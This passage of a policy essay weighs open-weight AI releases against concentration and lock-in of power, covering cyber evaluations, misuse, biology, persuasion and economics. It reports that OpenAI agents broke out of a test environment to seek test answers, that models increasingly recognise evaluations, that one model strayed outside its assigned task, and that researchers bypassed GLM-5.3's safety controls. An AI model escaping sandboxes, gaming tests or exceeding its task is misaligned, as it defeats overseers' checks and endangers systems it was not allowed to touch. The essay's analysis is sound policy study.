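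Open weights are most useful to a country as one part of that approach. A state that already has the chips to run them can keep AI services working in its hospitals and tax office during a dispute with a foreign developer, but it cannot expand those services or replace worn-out machines if the country that controls the chip supply refuses to sell it more.

### Whom a ban would reach

No law can delete copies of a model that people have already downloaded. The House committees admit that tracing them is difficult, because a developer can adapt a model, rename it and build it into another product. Lawmakers would also have to decide what counts as a Chinese model. Cursor's Composer 2, for example, started from Moonshot's weights, but most of the computing power used to build it went into Cursor's own training.

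A ban could still have a considerable effect. *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, published by Tech Policy Press, points out that most people get weights from a site like Hugging Face or run them on servers from Amazon, Google or Microsoft, all of which an American ban could reach. This argument is strongest for a model like K3, which few people can run without a data centre, and much weaker for a model that fits on a laptop. Foreign sites could continue to offer both.

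The trade blacklist that officials considered in July restricts what American companies may sell to a listed company, but it does not stop Americans from using that company's products. Z.ai was already on the list, yet it still contributed to July's growth in spending on open-weight models.

Only companies with lawyers and reputations to protect would obey a full ban, and they would have to pay more for AI. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would gain customers. So might American developers of open models, such as Meta, Nvidia and Reflection, although all three signed the letter against restrictions. Brookings, in *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership*, compares a ban with America's punitive tariffs on Chinese electric cars, which it blames for higher prices. It warns that bans invite retaliation and weaken the incentive to innovate.

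A ban limited to government systems would avoid most of these problems, because agencies can write it into their contracts and check whether suppliers comply. CNAS (2026), an American think tank, proposes that the Commerce Department also publish a security assessment of each advanced Chinese system within 72 hours of its release. That would help private companies decide for themselves whether to use it, though three days is very little time to find a well-hidden flaw.

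None of these measures would bind customers outside the United States. A Kenyan bank or an Indonesian ministry could keep using Chinese models after an American ban, and American cloud companies that had to stop hosting them would lose that business to foreign hosts.

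## Does wide access to capable models restrain the powerful or arm more attackers?

Open release might protect people from domination by giving them AI as good as any would-be ruler's. If many groups hold similar systems, none can easily overpower the rest. A small state could find flaws in its power grid before an enemy does. Journalists could search a million leaked documents with a model that no company or ministry can switch off, and citizens could check official forecasts without relying on the government's software.

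This balancing argument assumes that the groups have similarly capable models and similar hardware to run them on, and that defending is no harder than attacking. If attacking is much easier, giving everyone the same model leaves everyone less safe, including the people the release is meant to protect.

The argument against open release mainly concerns attackers whom a balance of power would not restrain. A state that launches a devastating attack risks retaliation against its cities, but a terrorist group may have nothing comparable to lose, and a criminal may expect never to be caught. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) want governments to keep AI that could serve as a weapon away from terrorists and small pariah states, much as governments have tried to keep uranium from them. Open weights are hard to fit into such a policy because nobody can recall them.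 Bengio and colleagues explain that malicious users can also retrain a downloaded model to undo its safety training. If a developer finds a flaw after release, it cannot make anyone install the corrected version.

### Cyber security

Open-weight models are still worse at hacking than the best closed ones, but they are no longer harmless. The open-weight model Kimi K3 reached step 17 of AISI's 32-step simulated attack on average, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models, according to *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best closed models did so in six and seven. In the assessment's Chrome tests, K3 never hijacked the target, while the leading models succeeded on an average of 20 of 41 known flaws.

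For a real attacker, the closed models' advantage is smaller than these figures suggest. The testers switched off the American models' safeguards to measure everything they could do, but the public versions have those safeguards on and often refuse to help with attacks. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting them.

Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, narrowed the gap further. In August, Z.ai postponed publishing the model's weights by two weeks to strengthen its safety controls, because it was so good at finding and exploiting flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) got past those controls in 64% to 100% of simulated tests, using simple techniques that failed against Claude.

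Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai. They write that models with abilities similar to those of Claude Mythos Preview "have now arrived", which may be slightly premature. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, from Epoch AI, estimates a lag that puts GLM-5.3 level with the best closed models of early 2026, before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

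AISI describes such a lag as preparation time, in which defenders with access to the best closed models can repair their systems before attackers get similar tools. Anthropic's partners in Project Glasswing used this time to find more than 10,000 flaws in important software. But the lag helps only those who get early access from a developer, or who use software that an early partner has repaired.

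Hardware matters less in this field than in a general contest for power, because a small organisation only has to check its own systems. Prices are also low. On tasks that both models always solved, AISI paid $15.17 per task for Opus 4.6 and $6.12 for GLM-5.2. DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28 per task, compared with $12.50 for Opus 4.5. A charity could afford to test its website at these prices, but a criminal could also afford to probe thousands.

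A test in November 2026 by the Israeli company A Security supports the same conclusion. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test* reports that the company planted 14 flaws in each of several newly built web applications, so no model could have seen them in training. It ran two Chinese open-weight models and five closed models from Google, xAI and OpenAI three times each. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash had the best result, finding 93% of the flaws in every run at $0.81 per flaw. The cheapest closed model cost $9.54 per flaw, though these prices leave out several parts of a full scan. DeepSeek's model also strayed outside its assigned task more often than the others. This would matter little to an attacker, but a defender's agent might interfere with systems it has no permission to touch.

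### The defence of Hugging Face

In July 2026, Hugging Face was investigating an intrusion detected by its monitoring system, which uses language models to sort security alerts. Investigators needed a model to examine the attacker's code and help them make sense of more than 17,000 recorded actions. They first tried leading closed models through commercial services, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* names Claude Opus and Fable among the models that refused.

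The investigators turned to GLM-5.2 and ran it on Hugging Face's own machines, so they never sent the stolen credentials in the records outside the company. The model helped them reconstruct the attack in hours instead of the usual days.

In an interview with Forlini (2026) for *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, whose business depends on open models, argued that defenders need the same capabilities as attackers because attackers ignore safeguards. He said open source is the fastest way to make those capabilities available to everyone. The company's own disclosure is more cautious, recommending that defenders have a capable model ready to run before an attack but adding that this is "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

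Closed developers could have prevented the refusals by approving known security teams in advance. The records would still have left Hugging Face unless the developer also let the company run the model on its own machines. An organisation without suitable hardware would have had to rent some during the attack, so the case supports open weights most strongly for defenders who already have the hardware.

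Keeping weights private had not prevented the attack. The OpenAI agents that carried it out were closed models with their safeguards switched off, according to Help Net Security's *Hugging Face breach reignites open-weights debate, raises liability questions* (2026). They broke out of their test environment to look for the answers to the test. OpenAI could later identify its own models as the source, which nobody could have counted on if an anonymous user had run a downloaded model.

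### What happens as both sides improve

Access to the same model can favour attackers at first and defenders later. Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe explain why in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019), which examines what happens when both sides of a conflict invest more. A small army cannot guard a long border, so when both armies grow, the attacker at first has more troops to send through the gaps. Once the defender has enough soldiers to cover the whole border, further growth on both sides helps the defender.

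Something similar can happen with software. Suppose a program has N flaws. The attacker finds each flaw with probability a, and the defender finds and repairs each with probability d. If they search independently, the expected number of flaws the attacker can use is N × a × (1 − d). The table shows this number for a program with 20 flaws.

| Attacker finds | Defender finds and repairs | Usable flaws, on average | Chance of at least one |
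|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 1.8 | 85% |
| 50% | 50% | 5 | Over 99% |
| 90% | 90% | 1.8 | 85% |
| 99% | 99% | 0.2 | 18% |
| 90% | 10% | 16.2 | Nearly 100% |
| 10% | 90% | 0.2 | 18% |

The attacker gains when both sides improve from 10% to 50%, and the defender gains when both improve from 50% to 99%. Even so, equal tools have to become extremely good before the program is reasonably safe. When the attacker has a good tool and the defender has a poor one, the attacker can use almost every flaw, which is why defenders object so strongly to models that refuse to help them. The last row shows the value of giving defenders a head start.

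These numbers hold only if the defender repairs every flaw it finds. But a hospital may be unable to update an old scanner without taking it out of use. If owners install only half of the repairs, ten of the 20 flaws stay open even when both sides have perfect tools, and better models then mostly help attackers. Whether wide access makes software safer therefore depends as much on how quickly owners update their systems as on who has which model.

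Some governments have already turned to preparing for AI-assisted attacks. In June 2026 the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States and four other English-speaking countries, warned organisations that AI was making attacks faster and more sophisticated. In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Uren (2026) takes the warning to mean that the agencies no longer think anyone can keep AI's offensive abilities from malicious users.

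### Recorded misuse

The evidence that criminals use open models is solid, but it gives little idea of how much harm they do. Over 293 days, the security companies SentinelOne and Censys examined thousands of open models running on computers that anyone could reach over the internet, according to *Open-Source AI Models Vulnerable to Criminal Misuse, Researchers Warn* (2026), a Reuters report carried by Newsmax. They could read the operator's standing instructions for about a quarter of the models. Of that quarter, 7.5%, or about 2% of all the models observed, had instructions that could enable harm, such as fraud, harassment or the theft of personal data. In hundreds of cases someone had deliberately removed the model's safeguards. Nobody knows what the models with unreadable instructions were doing, and the study would also have missed any models that careful criminals kept off the public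 internet.

Palo Alto Networks, another security company, caught a criminal using a DeepSeek model to direct an autonomous hacking agent. The agent chose its targets and tried known attacks on them within minutes, which would normally take many hours. Both attempts failed, according to Punto Informatico's *Agente AI con DeepSeek usato per colpire server vulnerabili*.

Misuse of closed models is easier to document than misuse of open ones. In 2026 Anthropic revealed that people had used Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons. It was able to ban and report the accounts because the requests had passed through its own service. Someone who put the same questions to a downloaded model would leave no record with its developer. Counts of known cases may therefore understate the misuse of open models relative to closed ones.

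Many researchers prefer to ask about a release's marginal risk, which is the danger it adds to that from existing models and tools. This is a sensible test for a single decision, but Bengio and colleagues warn that small increases can accumulate. If each of 14 releases raised the risk by 5%, the total risk would almost double.

### Biology

The balancing argument is weakest in biology, because having the same model as an attacker does not protect anyone from a virus. In his July reply to the industry letter, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that sufficiently capable models might help people quickly turn a virus into a pandemic weapon using widely available materials. He argued that defending against one would take years even in the best case, citing Operation Warp Speed, the American vaccine programme of 2020, as an example. A downloaded model does not provide the trials,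 factories and people needed to test, make and administer a vaccine.

Attackers also face physical obstacles. The Japanese technology site @IT, summarising an analysis by the research firm RedMonk, notes the objection that building a biological weapon is far harder in practice than attacking software. An attacker needs materials, equipment and laboratory skill, and may fail for reasons that better written instructions would not fix.

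The evidence doesn't settle how much AI lowers these barriers. According to Bengio and colleagues, several developers released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices. That justifies caution, but it is far from proof that a novice could succeed. Bengio and colleagues also cite a study that found attackers currently have the advantage in biosecurity and suggested that AI might increase it.

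Some safeguards can still work after a model is openly released. Developers can remove dangerous material from the training data. Bengio and colleagues report that this can resist harmful retraining ten times more effectively than defences added after training, though it may make the model less useful for legitimate biology. To test its open gpt-oss models before release, OpenAI retrained them for harmful purposes and reported that they stayed below its threshold for high risk. Companies that make DNA to order can also screen requests for dangerous sequences, whichever AI the customer used.

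### Persuasion

Weaker groups can match stronger ones most easily in persuasion. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al., 2025) reports three experiments with almost 77,000 people, in which training and instructing a model to persuade increased its persuasiveness more than using a larger model did. A small party with an open model might therefore be nearly as persuasive as a rich opponent. The methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate.

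An audience is the scarce resource here. A government that controls television, or a company whose assistant answers most of a country's questions, can reach people whom an activist with an equally good model cannot. Releasing weights gives the activist better arguments and removes one company's control over how the model answers, but it doesn't bring her an audience.

Defence is also harder than attack in some ways. Inventing a false story takes seconds, while a journalist may need days to disprove it, and Bengio and colleagues report that methods for identifying AI-generated content have limited success. Still, a false claim can fail where a computer attack would succeed, because people may distrust its source or hear the other side. Widely available models could help newsrooms and campaign groups reply faster. One persuasive system without competitors is probably more dangerous to public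 debate than many systems producing opposing arguments.

### The industry letter and Amodei's reply

In the July 2026 letter, which Microsoft published, the companies argued that broad access helps defenders. They wrote that attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need comparably capable models to detect, simulate and respond to new threats. They added that many teams can find and fix flaws in a model they are free to examine, while closed models can be breached or fail in ways that outsiders never see.

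Amodei objected to the assumption that open release must help defenders, and thought it "at least as likely" to help attackers. He wanted to settle the question for each model before its release, using the safety tests he had proposed. He also mentioned research into training methods that might make open models safer.

The signatories have the stronger argument for much of cyber security, where defenders can find the same flaws as attackers and repair them. Hugging Face's experience supports them. Amodei has the stronger argument for biology. The signatories' comparison with open-source software is also less reassuring than it looks. Programmers can repair a flaw in shared software and most users will want the repair, but people who want an open model's help to do harm will keep the old version after researchers discover the problem.

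They also disagree about how much evidence should come before a restriction. The letter calls for "protections tied to real and demonstrated harms". That is reasonable for products a company can withdraw, but once a dangerous model is public, evidence of harm comes too late to prevent it. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested, so the tests that Amodei's rule relies on may miss a dangerous ability. Testing before release is at least feasible. The British and American institutes published their assessment of K3 four days before Moonshot released the weights, although they called it preliminary and ran only a few tests.

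### How dispersed capability could concentrate power

Wide access to capable models could help a small group seize power by reducing the number of people it needs. Plotters have to keep other forces from responding in time, for example by shutting down an army's communications or a capital's payment systems during a disputed election. Today that would take a team of rare specialists, but a handful of people might manage it with a sufficiently capable cyber model. A model good enough to get past the defences of the systems they attacked would suffice, even if better models existed.

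However, taking control of a country requires getting people to obey orders, and disruption alone does not achieve that. People who already hold office or command troops are the most likely to benefit, because they could use the confusion to claim emergency powers. An isolated group of hackers would more probably cause chaos that somebody else exploited.

Fear of attacks could also concentrate power, even if most attacks failed. Nick Bostrom sets out the underlying argument in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls stand for technologies that are beneficial or mixed, but one might be black, which stands for a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nuclear weapons require rare materials and large facilities, but Bostrom imagines a world in which anyone could make something equally destructive at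 home, and a few people among billions would use it.

Bostrom calls the present state of the world the "semi-anarchic default condition", in which states cannot reliably stop people from secretly preparing an attack, no authority can make all states cooperate, and people have many different motives. He hypothesises that continued technological development will at some point make devastation extremely likely unless the world leaves this condition. One way out would be surveillance good enough to catch almost any plot in time. In his most extreme illustration, everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones, and AI alerts human officers to suspicious behaviour. He acknowledges that such a system could serve a tyrant, and does not propose building it now.

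Governments can act on a milder version of the hypothesis without accepting all of it. The US order against Fable 5, for example, followed a report that someone could bypass one model's safeguards. Because the model was closed, officials could direct the order at one company. To exercise the same control over open weights, they would have to watch data centres, hosting sites and perhaps private computers. Open release could therefore lead to more intrusive government than closed release, particularly if a frightened public demanded action after a successful attack.

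### Resilience instead of restriction

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that restricting access would itself concentrate power dangerously. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they expect AI to transform society over decades, as electricity did, and reject the idea of it as a separate, superintelligent species. In their view, institutions have time to adapt, and governments should make society resilient, so that it can withstand misuse and recover from it.

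They doubt that safeguards inside a model can provide most of the protection against misuse. A request for a persuasive email does not show whether the user wants to sell shoes or steal passwords. Email filters and banks have more of the relevant information. Hugging Face ran into the same difficulty when safeguards misidentified an investigator as an attacker.

Narayanan and Kapoor also think that restricting powerful AI to a few developers would be very hard to enforce and would make society more fragile. Everyone would depend on those developers, so a single failure, theft or abuse of power could affect everyone. Fewer independent researchers could look for problems. Governments would need extensive powers to find and stop unlicensed models, and the next government would have those powers too.

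This argument is persuasive for fraud, propaganda and most computer crime, where the main defences lie outside the model. But it depends heavily on defenders having time, and open-weight models catch up on cyber tasks within months, while an electricity company may take years to replace vulnerable equipment. In biology, a single successful attack could do so much harm that recovering afterwards is a poor substitute for prevention. Resilience also doesn't require every model to be open. A government could pay for better vaccines and software repairs while asking developers to hold back the few models that fail a serious test.

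Restricting models is tempting partly because it can look cheaper than building resilience to AI. Bengio and colleagues found little evidence on how well resilience measures work against AI, and many of these measures are still at an early stage. The OpenAI Foundation has pledged $25 billion to causes that include resilience, but public programmes are far smaller. AISI's grants for protecting society's systems total up to £4 million, whereas private investment in generative AI came to $33.9 billion in 2024.

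## How could concentrated or dispersed power become permanent?

Dictatorships and empires have always been vulnerable to the death of their rulers, the loss of their supporters, popular revolt, economic failure and stronger enemies. Some researchers argue that advanced AI could remove most of these threats, resulting in lock-in, a state of affairs that is very hard to reverse even if most people want it changed. Dispersed power could also become locked in, though often in a form that supporters of dispersal would not want.

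### Why concentrated power has ended in the past

Rulers die, and their successors may want something different. Francisco Franco ruled Spain until his death in 1975, and the king he had chosen to succeed him oversaw free elections less than two years later. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, cites the economist Bryan Caplan's view that succession was by far the largest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and Communist China. It also cites an analysis by Anders Sandberg, who found that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if nobody aged, evidently because most fall for other reasons first. AI could still make death matter less, because a system trained to pursue a ruler's aims would not age, and medical advances might keep the ruler alive. The philosopher William MacAskill adds in Forethought's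 *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) that people who expected to live indefinitely would have a stronger selfish reason to hold on to power.

A ruler's supporters can also defect. In December 1989 the Romanian army, which had been firing on protesters, changed sides, and Nicolae Ceaușescu fled the capital the same day. Machines that reliably obeyed a ruler would remove most of this danger, but the few people who still had access to the ruler and the machines would remain a risk.

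Revolts and general strikes would become ineffective once machines did all the economic and military work, according to 80,000 Hours. MacAskill thinks a ruler might not even face discontent, because most of the beings in such a society would probably be AI systems, and whoever designed them could make them approve of the regime.

Economic failure does not reliably bring down rulers. Stagnation helped push Soviet leaders into the reforms that ended their rule, but the Kim family kept control of North Korea through a famine in the 1990s that killed hundreds of thousands of people. Economic failure brings down a regime when the regime can no longer pay its soldiers or when its officials stop believing in it. An AI workforce needs electricity and spare parts instead of wages, so a ruler who relied on one could survive a collapse in living standards as long as the machines kept running.

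Foreign defeat is the hardest of these dangers for a dictatorship to remove. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted 12 years because other countries destroyed it, and AI at home would not have protected it from enemies who had AI too. Foreign countries can also weaken a regime by example. Caplan argues that Soviet party members lost faith in their system partly because people in freer countries were visibly richer and happier. A dictatorship could escape both pressures only by dominating the world or by defending itself so well that no outsider could reach it.

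Rulers also lose power through their own mistakes. Augusto Pinochet held a referendum in Chile in 1988 that he expected to win, lost it, and left the presidency in 1990. MacAskill expects better forecasts from AI to make such mistakes much rarer.

### The argument for a permanent institution

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that if artificial general intelligence (AGI) existed, an institution built on it could pursue almost any set of goals for millions of years, and plausibly for trillions. By AGI they mean AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any human. They focus on whether such an institution is feasible and say much less about whether anyone would choose to create one.

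The argument begins with how an institution could store its goals. Written rules become ambiguous because their authors are no longer there to explain them. The institution could instead store an entire AI mind that had discussed the founders' wishes with them at length, and consult it when a new kind of case came up. MacAskill compares this to asking the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton what the US Constitution means.

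The stored mind need not decay, because the institution can correct errors in one copy by comparing it with others. Suppose each copy of a piece of data has a one in 1,000 chance of being wrong, independently of the other copies. The majority of three copies will then be wrong about three times in a million, and the majority of five about once in 100 million. A fire can destroy many pieces of data at once, so the institution would also keep copies in distant places.

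AI systems would then have to carry out the goals faithfully. They would need to keep learning about the world, and this might change their goals. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest that the institution could frequently reset its systems to a tested version, have a fresh copy of the original mind decide difficult cases, and let many copies vote. If it still feared change, it could forbid research into troublesome ideas or stop technological progress altogether.

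Using AI to make power permanent requires control over the AI, but a simpler kind than today's developers need. AI of roughly human ability would be enough. An institution that already dominated the world could ban more capable but less reliable systems, so it could spend as long as it liked on testing.

The last step is that few outside forces could threaten a dominant institution. It would have no foreign enemy, and nobody could hurt it by refusing to work. Few natural disasters affect the whole planet, and machines running on nuclear power could survive years of darkened skies after an asteroid strike. To prevent a rebellion, the institution would probably only have to stop people from building weapons of mass destruction, creating a rival power or escaping into space.

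In the extreme case, whoever holds power could assign an AI system to watch each person. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman estimate that renting enough chips to match a human brain cost about $10 an hour in 2022. At that price, watching eight billion people around the clock would cost about $700 trillion a year, several times the world's total output. Total surveillance would therefore require much cheaper computing or a much richer world, and they expect AGI to bring both.

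### Where the argument could fail

Preserving a file perfectly does not guarantee that it will keep working as intended. The economist Robin Hanson (2022), replying to a book by MacAskill in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, points out that software is immortal, yet it "consistently rots" and its values often change. A program usually rots because the world around it changes, even if every bit stays the same. A mind stored for centuries would have to learn about the society of the day before it could judge a case, and its answer might depend on who briefed it. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest briefing several copies differently and having them debate the answer. That should help, but the copies might still disagree.

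The weakest step is relying on AI to carry out the goals, and Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman are less sure of it than of the other two. Nobody yet knows how to make very capable AI reliably pursue chosen goals. Letting copies vote removes random errors, but identical copies share the same systematic flaws, so a mistake the founders missed could affect every court and police force at once. The reply is that if control failed, misaligned AI would probably end up ruling, and ordinary politics would not return. That may be right, but rule by misaligned AI would be a different kind of lock-in from the one the founders planned.

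The founders might also quarrel. They would have to agree on the goals before handing over control, and each would have a reason to add something in their own favour. Using copies of a single ruler would not necessarily solve this. MacAskill imagines Stalin uploading his mind and filling the Politburo, police and army with copies of himself. But Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman note that copies of a human mind could come into conflict, because each would want its own happiness. Stalin had many of his closest colleagues killed, so his copies might turn on each other.

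Unexpected changes could also end the institution. Halting research would protect it from new ideas from within but leave it less able to deal with surprises. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman are especially unsure about cyber security, because a single attack might spread through a centralised world but do less damage to a divided one. They also accept that an alien civilisation could be stronger than the institution, and Hanson expects competition from aliens within roughly a billion years.

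More importantly for people alive today, the argument assumes that one institution already dominates the world. Hanson thinks only one scenario in MacAskill's book could produce such dominance, in which a single AI system suddenly leaps ahead of everyone else, and he doubts it will happen.

In a later essay, MacAskill suggests that a regime could become permanent gradually, a process he calls "lock-in escape velocity". A government that is secure for 10 years uses them to become secure for 20 more, then for another 40, and so on. If it had a 90% chance of surviving each period, its chance of still being in power after ten periods, or about 10,000 years, would be 35%. The regime has a good chance of lasting indefinitely only if the risk per period keeps falling. If the risk halved each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, the chance of surviving forever would be about 81%.

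Holden Karnofsky (2021), in *Weak point in “most important century”*, counts lock-in among the weakest parts of his case that this century may be the most important in history. The case that a regime could remain stable for billions of years is speculative, but a regime could be a disaster for everyone living under it without lasting nearly that long. The case that reliable AI could keep a dominant regime in power for centuries is much stronger.

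### Advantages that need no superintelligence

A successful AI developer can spend its revenue on computing power, which lets it build better models and serve more customers, which brings in more revenue. Whether this loop widens the developer's lead depends on how much revenue additional computing power brings in. Suppose each developer's revenue is proportional to C^a, where C is its computing power, and a leader and its rival spend the same share of revenue on next year's computing power. If the leader has r times its rival's computing power this year, it will have r^a times as much next year. A leader that starts with three times its rival's computing power keeps that ratio if a is 1. After five years, the ratio grows to about 15 if a is 1.2 and falls to about 1.4 if a is 0.8.

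The value of a is unknown and may differ between markets. Anthropic's share of spending on Vercel's gateway halved, which is evidence against a strong feedback loop among customers who can switch easily. Rivals also don't have to wait for revenue, because investors may fund them in advance, and Google can use its advertising profits. But if investors came to believe that the leader would win, they might stop funding its rivals, which would strengthen the loop.

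Regulation can protect established companies even when nobody intends it to. Safety checks that cost $20 million a year would take 0.1% of the revenue of a company that earns $20 billion, but 20% of the revenue of one that earns $100 million. The larger company can also afford to help write the rules. New York capped the number of its taxi licences in 1937, and by 2014 a single licence could sell for more than $1 million, which gave owners a strong reason to oppose new ones. Ride-hailing apps then destroyed most of that value within a few years, partly because they operated outside the licensing system.

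Licences for frontier AI might be harder to get around than taxi licences if the same authority also controlled access to chips. Hanson worries more generally that giving central bodies the power to limit competition can itself lead to lock-in. This is a good reason to be careful about who can change or end a licensing scheme, but a weaker argument against having any rules, since a dominant company can also exclude competitors through exclusive contracts and mergers.

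Switching costs make customers stay with a supplier they would not choose again. Switching is easy for developers on Vercel's gateway, but much harder for a company whose AI agents have years of records, permissions and custom training. Suppose the company pays its supplier $10 million a year, a rival charges 20% less, and the move would cost $5 million. The company would need two and a half years to recover that cost, and the rival might have raised its price by then. Governments may find it hardest to switch, because a tax office or a police force cannot stop work while it replaces its systems.

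All three advantages can disappear when technology changes. IBM dominated computing in the 1970s and Nokia dominated mobile phones in 2007, but both lost their positions to companies that did better with the next generation of products. These examples are less reassuring if the leading AI company can automate invention, since it might then produce the next generation of products too.

### When capital replaces labour

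Ownership could also become permanently concentrated even if no company stays dominant, as the economist Philip Trammell and the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel argue in *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025). They start from Thomas Piketty's claim that wealth tends to become ever more unequal because the rich save more and earn higher returns. They think he was wrong about the past. Machines needed workers, so when the rich built more machines, each machine earned less and each worker earned more. They expect this check on inequality to end once AI and robots can do all the work.

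The argument depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily firms replace workers with machines when wages rise relative to the cost of machines. If firms use 2% more machinery per worker when wages rise by 1% relative to that cost, the elasticity is 2. In the usual simple model, with elasticity σ, capital K and labour L, the ratio of capital's income to labour's income is proportional to (K/L)^((σ−1)/σ). In the table, capital initially receives a third of all income.

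| Elasticity (σ) | Capital's share after capital per worker grows 100-fold | After it grows 10,000-fold |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5% | Under 0.01% |
| 1 | 33% | 33% |
| 2 | 83% | 98% |

Most studies estimate that the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor is below 1. This fits the past, when accumulating capital did not by itself make its owners' share of income rise dramatically. Trammell and Patel expect AI to push the elasticity above 1.

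After full automation, most people would depend on what they own, and ownership is very unequal. The Gini coefficient measures inequality from 0, when everyone has the same, to 1, when one person has everything. For the United States, Trammell and Patel put it at 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and well over 0.9 for publicly traded shares. They suggest that after full automation, the coefficient for income might settle at around 0.95, even if everyone saved at the same rate and earned the same return. The highest income coefficient on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

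The wealth gap would probably keep widening. If one family's wealth grows by 5% a year and another's by 3%, the ratio between them doubles about every 36 years. Rich investors can also invest in private companies that others cannot easily buy into. These companies' share of US corporate capital has risen from 8% in 2000 to 19% now. Poor countries would lose their usual way of catching up, which is to import machines that make their cheap labour more productive.

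In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, Albrecht (2026) accepts that capital's share of income may rise but doubts that it will reach 100%. That would require either machines that replace people perfectly in every task or capital that keeps growing without limit. Investors stop adding capital when the return no longer covers its loss of value plus the 3% to 5% a year they want for waiting. Scarce land or energy could reduce that return, and rapid progress raises the return investors need by making last year's chips and models obsolete. Capital's share might therefore stop at 60% or 70%. Albrecht adds that as long as workers still matter, a tax on capital would hurt them by discouraging investment. Trammell and Patel, by contrast, regard a global, highly progressive tax on capital as essentially the only way to prevent extreme inequality.

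Albrecht's reply is convincing about the endpoint but less so about power. He treats inequality as the division of income between capital and labour, which he admits is a big simplification. If capital received 70% of income and a small minority owned most of it, that minority would have enormous influence even if workers still earned wages. Workers can also lose while the economy grows. Paul Krugman recalls that David Ricardo, writing during the Industrial Revolution, came to believe that machinery could lower wages while raising total output. Economists still debate whether it did so at the time.

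Wealth gives people lasting power only if they can keep it. In *Dos Capital*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz points out that Trammell and Patel's conclusion assumes, among other things, a stable world in which heirs inherit and humanity continues to do well. A state could tax the owners or seize their property. Owners of robot factories who have no army depend on a government they don't control to enforce their property rights.

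### Can dispersed power last?

Nobody can take back published weights, so the spread of a particular capability is close to irreversible. The spread of power is easier to reverse, because the weights become outdated and a government that controlled the supply of chips could gradually reduce the number of machines people have to run them on.

A balance between states could be more durable. MacAskill argues that if defence remained much easier than attack, even weak states could hold their territory indefinitely. Castles and trenches gave defenders such an advantage until attackers found ways to overcome them, but with advanced technology there might eventually be no new weapons left to discover. States could also sign treaties and train their military and police AI to enforce them, provided each could verify what the others' systems would do.

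If strong defences prevented conquest, power could remain dispersed among states but concentrated within them. Twenty states could each be safe from the others while a dictator ruled every one, and the same defences would prevent outside rescue. Whoever held territory when those defences were established would keep it, so the original distribution would matter a great deal.

Power could also be dispersed among companies and governments but slip away from the people in charge of them. Kulveit and colleagues fear this gradual disempowerment. For example, two banks might each earn $10 million a year while human staff approve every loan. If only one bank lets AI approve loans immediately, it wins customers and earns $14 million while the other earns $6 million. If both do, neither gains customers, and each earns $9 million because some of the loans turn out badly. Each bank earns more by removing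 its staff from loan approval, whatever the other does, but both earn less than if they had both kept their staff.

Suppose two competing banks replace their loan officers with AI. At first, either bank could hire the officers back. Ten years later, the experienced officers have retired, nobody has trained replacements, and the banks' other systems depend on instant decisions. Removing one bank's managers would not reverse this, because its competitors would carry on using AI. The same could happen in courts, ministries and armies.

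Competition does not always have this effect. Regulators require two pilots on large passenger aircraft, so no airline can gain an advantage by flying with one. A similar rule could keep people in charge of important decisions if it applied to every competitor and the people had enough time and knowledge to disagree with the machine. Such rules are harder to maintain between countries, particularly for weapons. The argument also leaves open how much control owners would lose if their AI systems faithfully followed their interests. The result would look more like Trammell and Patel's world of rich heirs if owners kept control, whereas losing it would leave the heirs powerless too.

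Thousands of organisations might run their own copies of one family of open models and feel independent, even though all the copies shared the same flaws and biases. An attacker who found one flaw could use it against all of these organisations, and a secret loyalty in the original model might survive in many models derived from it. Llama's quick loss of popularity suggests that the dominance of one open family is temporary, but switching to another would be harder if only one developer could still afford to release strong models.

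### From one state to the other

Dispersed power could become concentrated if one country's economy outgrew the rest, as 80,000 Hours describes. If a country started with a quarter of the world's output and grew by 30% a year while everyone else grew by 3%, it would have 99% of the total after about 25 years. If it grew by 10% a year, this would take about 87 years. Other countries could prevent this by copying the technology, trading for it or joining forces. Dispersal could also end if developers stopped publishing their best models, if AI research gave one company a growing lead, or if frightened voters accepted much stronger surveillance after an attack.

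Concentrated power can break up too, sometimes quickly. An employee or a spy could leak a closed model's weights, as happened with Meta's first Llama model, but that would not spread the chips needed to run them. Courts have broken up companies that looked impossible to challenge, including Standard Oil in 1911. The American telephone company AT&T gave up its local networks in 1984 to settle a government lawsuit. Both cases depended on a government stronger than the company. A world government would have no stronger government above it, so its power would disperse only if its leaders gave it up, fell out with each other or lost control of their systems.

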